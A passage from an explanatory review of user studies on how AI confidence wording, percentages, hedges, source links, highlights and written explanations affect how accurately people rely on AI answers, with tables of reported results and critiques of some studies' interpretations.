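With the usual wording, people were only slightly better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Some of this overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment but on 85% of a larger sample. Someone who knew its usual accuracy would therefore have expected too much of it in the experiment.

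The second experiment varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. People's estimates followed the wording closely. They also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that matches its wording to its confidence by keeping only the estimates for which the two happened to match. No participant used such a system. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" at a confidence of up to 65% and "sure" above 75%. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, so the results in the table are somewhat optimistic. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's ECE was 0.20 and its AUROC was 0.65, both still better than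 with the usual wording.

But matched wording did not improve decisions. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51% of the time and the model was right 52% of the time. With PaLM 2, the figures were 45% and 47%. When participants rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. As in the income experiment, people could recognise a doubtful answer but could not supply a better one.

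### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source, so anyone who doubted an answer could check it. Three groups saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong, and a fourth had no AI. In one of the Copilot groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The third saw the answers without hedges.

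| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's answers | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Accuracy | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Minutes per question | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The figure for agreement without AI is how often people reached the same answer independently. First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. But the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly on either measure, so the experiment does not establish that first-person hedges work better. First-person hedges did make people less willing to use the system in future.

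The hedges appeared at random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. A further analysis suggests how they could still help. The table shows separate estimates of people's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| Group and answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
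| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw first-person hedges on some answers did better than people who saw no hedges, even on the answers without a hedge. "I'm not sure" may have made them more cautious about the whole system, while "It's not clear" may have affected only the answer it introduced. People's comments fit this reading, since 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the doubt on the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. These comparisons are exploratory and combine several statistical models, so small differences mean little.

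People in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of answers with a hedge and 23.0% of answers without one. A hedge that prompts a search can help people find the right answer, even when the hedge appears at random. By contrast, in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, an uncertainty bar for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their final answers without making those answers more accurate.

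The group without AI was the most accurate and the fastest. Nearly all of them searched the web, compared with about a fifth of those who saw unhedged AI answers. With an AI that was wrong half the time, hedging recovered much of the accuracy people lost by using the AI, but they would have done at least as well with an ordinary search.

### What people take "85% confident" to mean

Warren and colleagues showed eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, a chatbot's answers about the side effects of a medicine, including one version marked 85% and another marked 30%. The interviewees interpreted a percentage in different ways, which would lead them to behave quite differently.

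| Interpretation of "85% confident" | What the reader would expect |
|---|---|
| Chance of being right | About 15 in 100 such answers are wrong |
| Share of the answer that is right | This answer contains three false claims |
| Match with the source | Most of the answer agrees with the source, which could itself be wrong |
| The AI has already checked | No further check is needed |

Someone who takes 85% to mean the share of an answer that is correct has reason to look for errors in every answer with that rating. One interviewee said a percentage suggested the answer was "100% accurate to what the source said". The designs may have encouraged this reading, because one included an explanation that the confidence rating depended on the quality of the sources and another included a statement that reliable sources agreed.

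Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what a score represents and how the system calculated it. A phrase such as "about 85 in 100 answers like this are right" would rule out most other interpretations. This phrase resembles the wording in the income experiment, but the interviews did not test it.

### A survey and an experiment with 5,151 people

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. Most wanted to know when a chatbot was unsure, especially about health (79%) and legal matters (77%). Asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer, and people more often searched online or looked at the sources it gave. About 95% checked answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did.

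The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each participant looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. It appeared with one of six displays:

- no indicator
- a small label giving high or low confidence
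- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated the chatbot again. Across the four displays that included confidence, high confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence label, which the researchers had assigned without regard to correctness, influenced ratings about as much as correctness did. The label's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so high confidence also made wrong answers more believable.

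The next table gives the size of the differences in standard deviations. For the displays, it uses the largest significant difference between any two.

| | Before people knew whether the answer was right | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust: right or wrong answer | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| Trust: choice of display | 0.16 | Not significant |
| Overall impression: right or wrong answer | 0.12 | 2.40 |
| Overall impression: choice of display | 0.20 | Not significant |

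Once people knew whether the answer was correct, correctness had a very large effect and the differences between displays disappeared. We would expect this even if a display were useful, because an estimate of whether an answer is right adds nothing once people know. The result does suggest that a well-designed label will not protect a chatbot's reputation when users discover mistakes.

A wrong answer may damage trust more when it is shown with high confidence. After people learned whether the answer was right, trust fell more among those who had seen high confidence, and the size of this effect depended on whether the answer was right. Warren and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer cautious scores. Part of the drop may reflect a higher starting point, since high confidence had initially raised people's ratings.

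They also suggest that confidence displays worked less well for the medical question, which people were more sceptical about. But the effect of high rather than low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics.

The experiment shows how labels change first impressions, but not whether they improve decisions. Participants saw one example, could not open a source or ask a follow-up question, and had no decision to make. The confidence levels did not come from a model, so high confidence was no more likely to accompany a right answer than a wrong one. A calibrated score from a real model might work better.

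### Numbers, labels and words

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, although some found them vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated them. In the larger experiment, percentages received the lowest trust ratings before the reveal and small labels the highest. This does not show that labels are better, because the ratings combine answers marked 85% with answers marked 30%, and "30%" may convey more doubt than the words "low confidence".

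A label also hides differences that matter when the stakes are high. If "high confidence" covers everything above 80%, an answer with a 19% chance of error gets the same label as one with a 1% chance. That may be acceptable for a question about watering a plant, but not for one about choosing a dose of medicine. One interviewee said a label was enough for a simple question, but that for his health "I would want it to be 100%".

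Expressing confidence in words fits naturally into a conversation, but small changes in phrasing can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a trivia task to measure how the phrase introducing an answer affected how often people relied on it.

| Phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
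| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be due to chance. The gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is much larger, yet a developer might easily use the two phrases interchangeably. People treated "quite sure" and "completely sure" alike, so a system that used both could not convey a difference in confidence.

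Developers can test phrases on readers before using them. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) had a model write 50 versions of an answer at five levels of confidence, from high confidence to a refusal to answer, and people then annotated the expressions. The wording also has to suit the question. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the low-confidence version of the physics answer included a warning about possible "disagreement in the math world". This may have sounded odd because the problem was a simple division with one right answer.

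Percentages are easier to check than labels or words because developers can compare them directly with the share of answers that are correct. For a label or word, developers first have to find out what probability readers take it to mean.

### Source links as an alternative

A source link gives users evidence to examine, which a confidence score alone does not. Several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted sources alongside any score, so that they could see what the score was based on. They preferred links for particular claims, with a short extract from the source, because this reduced the work of checking. Some had followed links from chatbots to pages that did not exist.

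Links can reassure people who never open them. In the screenshot experiment, participants gave answers with source icons the highest average rating for accuracy, 3.79, although the difference from answers with percentages or bubbles was not quite statistically significant. The icons appeared beside both right and wrong answers, and participants could not click on them. Sohn, Hong and Park, who ran a pilot study combining citations with expressions of uncertainty, note that earlier research found citations sometimes made people too trusting.

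Even when links work, people use them less than they report. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, participants in the three AI groups clicked a link for 31% to 35% of questions, but said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources for 64% to 72%. One participant explained that it was enough for a link's title to agree with the AI.

Links do seem to help people who follow them. Palod and colleagues report that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in a later experiment by Kim and other colleagues. According to Warren and colleagues, the participants judged the AI's answers more accurately when they checked the sources, though they still accepted some wrong ones.

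### Confidence scores and expert decisions

In some experiments, people made better decisions when they saw confidence scores. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which numerical confidence helped people classify sentiment and answer questions better. Cohen and colleagues also included conditions that showed probabilities. Participants in many of these studies knew little about the subject, so it is useful to see how experts use a score.

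*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in two tournaments. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams did better with AI than either the people or the AI systems alone. They failed to adopt a correct suggestion more often (3.9%) than they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one (1.7%).

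When a team and an AI gave different answers, using the AI's confidence to decide which was right worked about as well as chance. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players correctly said nitrogen. One AI agreed with 87% confidence, while the other said carbon with 93% confidence.

A score can rank answers well overall and still fail in this way. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions. The experts agree with it on 70, and it gets all of those right, each with 95% confidence. They disagree with it on the other 30, and it gets half of those right, each with 80% confidence. The score's AUROC is 0.91 over all 100 questions, but only 0.5 on the 30 where the experts need help.

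Agreement from an AI could also mislead players: when one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of cases. Every team saw confidence scores together with explanations, so the tournament results don't show how much of the gain from using AI came from the scores. With practice, the players' error rate fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds.

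## Experiments that show heatmaps or explanations

If two answers have the same confidence score, the score cannot show which one is wrong. An explanation might show this, if wrong answers tend to come with reasons that look wrong to the reader. But an explanation can also make an answer more convincing, whether or not it is right.

### Highlights added to a confidence score

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on three tasks, with about 100 people in each condition. In two of the tasks, people decided whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or negative. A classifier suggested an answer and gave its confidence, and some participants also saw LIME highlights on the words that had most influenced the classifier. The third task used LSAT questions, with short written explanations instead of highlights.

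The researchers chose reviews on which the classifier was right 84% of the time, close to people's own accuracy, so that people and the classifier could correct each other's mistakes. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights. Adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, so the gains when it was right and the losses when it was wrong roughly cancelled out.

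Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw highlights did about 5% better than people who saw only the confidence score. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and seeing a few obvious ones may have taught them to be careful.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both labels whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the low-confidence answers less often but were not significantly more accurate. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set, so rejecting those answers indiscriminately would do more harm than good. Hand-chosen highlights did not significantly improve accuracy either, although 70% of people who saw them on beer reviews called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

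### Fake reviews and toxic comments

Highlights can appear to work much better when the AI is far more accurate than its users. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) tested how well people could spot fake hotel reviews, with 80 people in each condition. People alone were right 51% of the time, while the classifier was right 87% of the time. Seeing the classifier's label raised people's accuracy to 61.9%, and adding a heatmap of its ten most influential words raised it to 72.5%.

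This gain could come almost entirely from following the classifier more often. People with the heatmap followed it on 78.7% of reviews. Someone who followed it on a random 78.7% of reviews and chose the opposite label on the rest would expect an accuracy of

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.71

which is close to the 72.5% that people achieved. Heatmaps that highlighted random words also made people follow the classifier more often, on 73.4% of reviews. So did a statement that the classifier was only 50% accurate, although the effect disappeared when the statement added that it was correct "5 out of 10 times".

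*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) tested highlights on a task designed so that people could not do well just by agreeing with the AI. The 480 participants read comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and predicted how many other people would call each one toxic, choosing from four ranges. The AI picked the right range for only 37.5% of the comments. People who saw its prediction were right 52.5% of the time without highlights and 52.4% with them, and they agreed with the AI about equally often either way. Highlights cut the time per comment from about 12 seconds to about 10.

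When highlights appeared without a prediction, people underestimated the toxicity of 35.3% of comments, compared with 27.6% when they saw the comment alone. The software often highlighted nothing in comments it rated harmless, and readers may have taken the lack of highlights as a sign that a comment was harmless.

### Highlights that fit the reader's task

The words that influenced a model may not be the ones a person needs to make a decision. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 271 people short summaries and asked which of three news articles each summary came from. Everyone saw a model's score for how well each article matched the summary. On the hard questions, the articles shared a topic and differed only in small details.

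Using SHAP to highlight the words behind each score lowered accuracy on the hard questions from 46.6% to 35.2%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. In a question about a volcano in Chile, the detail that identified the right article was rising river levels, but SHAP did not clearly highlight it.

The researchers also designed highlights for this task, which marked the sentences in each article that most resembled each sentence of the summary. The better of two versions raised accuracy to 58.6% and cut the average time on hard questions from 42 to 33 seconds. Most people in every group said their highlights were helpful, including the group that SHAP had made less accurate.

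The table compares people's accuracy with and without attribution highlights in these four experiments. Everyone in the comparison saw the AI's prediction or score.

| Task | AI alone | People without highlights | People with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 84% | 89% | 88% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 61.9% | 72.5% |
| Toxic comments | 37.5% | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| Matching articles, hard questions | 33.3% | 46.6% | 35.2% |

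Highlights raised accuracy only on the fake reviews, where agreeing with the AI more often was enough to do better.

Task-specific highlights also helped people find critical errors in machine translations from Portuguese to English. Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023), in *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, marked phrases that differed in meaning between a sentence and its translation. Their software deletes a pair of corresponding phrases and measures whether the remaining texts become more similar. The highlights matched those of human annotators much better than LIME or SHAP did, which both did slightly worse than random highlighting. However, the highlights explain a separate model that compares the two texts, so they do not show why the translation system chose its words.

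The amount of text highlighted may matter too. In *More Than Words* (2021), highlighting single words slowed annotators down on one dataset without making them more accurate, while highlighting whole sentences gave higher accuracy in less time. On another dataset, both types of highlighting made annotators slower and less accurate. The difference in accuracy between word and sentence highlighting did not reach the study's threshold for significance on either dataset.

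### From classifiers to generated text

In most of these experiments, the highlights marked evidence in a text that people had to read and judge. A saliency map for a chatbot's answer highlights parts of the prompt, which the user may have written. If the answer came from facts the model learned in training, the prompt may contain no evidence. The classifier results therefore apply best to questions about a long document, where the user has to find the relevant passage. The article-matching experiment suggests that highlights help with this only if they mark the details that settle the question. The effect on acceptance may apply more widely, since even random highlights produced it.

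None of these experiments measured users' decisions after showing them a saliency map of the prompt behind a chatbot's answer. Eidt and Feldhus tested whether students understood such maps. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) surveyed 37 engineers and researchers for their opinions on highlights showing which parts of a prompt had influenced generated code or a code summary, but did not measure their decisions.

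*PaperTrail* (2026) measured how much people relied on a model's answers about research papers when a display linked the claims in those answers to evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this display than with an ordinary one, but they did not rely on its answers significantly less. The researchers suggest that the display itself may have seemed trustworthy, which could have offset participants' doubts about the model.

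### Heatmaps and written explanations for visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues compared heatmaps with written explanations and probabilities, but their heatmaps covered puzzle images rather than words. Each puzzle shows eight panels of shapes, and the task is to choose which of eight options completes the pattern. To make a heatmap, software applied ablation to pixels, blacking out one small square of an image at a time and measuring how much the AI's score for its chosen answer changed.

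In the first study, 27 students answered up to 16 puzzles. They first answered each one alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing a heatmap or a written explanation.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the heatmap or explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. Explanations also did not help people spot the AI's mistakes. When people had initially disagreed with a wrong answer from the AI, they were right 34% of the time both before and after the explanation. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

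In the second study, 100 students in five groups of 20 each solved ten puzzles. One group had no AI. The other four saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a heatmap, a written explanation or a probability for each option. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Students were right 24.6% of the time without AI and 53.5% to 60.5% of the time with it. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four AI groups.

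Error recovery was 37.5% (30 of 80 wrong answers) with probabilities and 16.2% (13 of 80) with written explanations. The gap is large, but the differences among the four AI groups fell just short of significance (p = .055). With 20 people per group, a few unusually careful or trusting participants can change the result considerably.

Besides the display, the groups differed in which AI answered and which puzzles they saw. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers for the group with written explanations, and DCNet, a network trained on this kind of puzzle, supplied them for the groups with heatmaps and probabilities. The group that saw only answers got half from each. The researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%. People may have corrected more of DCNet's errors because its puzzles were easier or its mistakes more obvious.

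The probabilities might have been more useful to software than to people. Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of a rule that accepts the AI's answer when its top probability leads the next by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. The rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities.

### Written explanations for logic questions

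Written explanations did much better in the third study, in which 80 students, again in groups of 20, each answered ten LSAT questions. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers for every group and was right on six of the ten.

| Display | Agreement with correct answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
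| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the AI's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group and were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery, which suggests a copying error in one of them. The evidence on accuracy is stronger than the evidence on error recovery because it also includes direct comparisons between groups.

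Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal logic, while someone solving a visual puzzle has to turn the words back into shapes. The probabilities were also less informative on the LSAT questions, because ChatGPT-5 often gave wrong answers a very high probability.

The content of the explanations may matter as much as the task. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences about every answer option and showed its text unedited, so readers could probably see its comments on the right option even when it chose a wrong one. The experts' explanations, from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, were also at most two sentences long. Comparing one-sided explanations with explanations of every option, using the same questions and the same AI, would show how much the content matters.

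### Arguments for and against an answer

An explanation can help people reject a wrong answer if it exposes a fault. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained inconsistent statements. According to Palod and colleagues, explanations in that experiment increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but these inconsistencies reduced reliance on the wrong ones.

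Palod and colleagues then tested whether an explanation could be designed to raise doubts. They gave 125 high school graduates, in five groups of 25, eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had answered half of them wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was right, and most could not solve the problems themselves. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments on both sides.

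| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues write that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But their own figures show that false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers than they did without an explanation.

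People who saw arguments on both sides showed the least false trust, but those who saw the full reasoning judged just as many answers correctly. The differences may be partly due to chance, because each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements. Two groups of that size would typically differ by several percentage points even if the displays had no effect. Palod and colleagues give no significance tests with these figures.

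People were poor judges of which explanations showed how the model had worked. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards. They gave the full reasoning, which DeepSeek R1 had produced before answering, the same rating in only 56.5% of cases. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% judged correctly when they did not find it helpful.

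### Written accounts of attribution scores

Some tools, like ELIA, have a language model turn attribution scores into prose. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations improve decisions. No people took part; GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations and also acted as the readers. The explanations covered a small statistical model's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, with attribution scores from SHAP.

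Across five experiments and 2,730 judgements, the written accounts never significantly improved accuracy. In one experiment, the AI readers estimated the size of the forecast's error, and some of them saw an account written for a different week.

| Information | Accuracy | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores without an account | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Scores and the right account | 47.9% | 3.95 |
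| Scores and an account of another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The right account significantly raised the AI readers' confidence. The account of another week raised it nearly as much, although the difference from no account was just short of significance. As with the random heatmaps in the fake-review experiment, the presence of an explanation seemed to matter more than its content.

Another experiment tested whether the readers could recognise an unreliable forecast. The researchers changed the recent consumption figures to values that didn't suit the season, such as very low use in winter. The AI readers flagged 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without a written account and 15% with one. They called 95.0% of the ordinary forecasts reliable without an account and 98.3% with one. If half the forecasts were unreliable, adding the account would lower overall accuracy from 62.5% to 56.7%.

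The written accounts described the attribution scores for the altered figures without mentioning that the figures were unusual. A faithful explanation of a prediction can therefore make bad input look normal. People might be more or less easily reassured than the AI readers. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual input before the written account, but they have not tested this.
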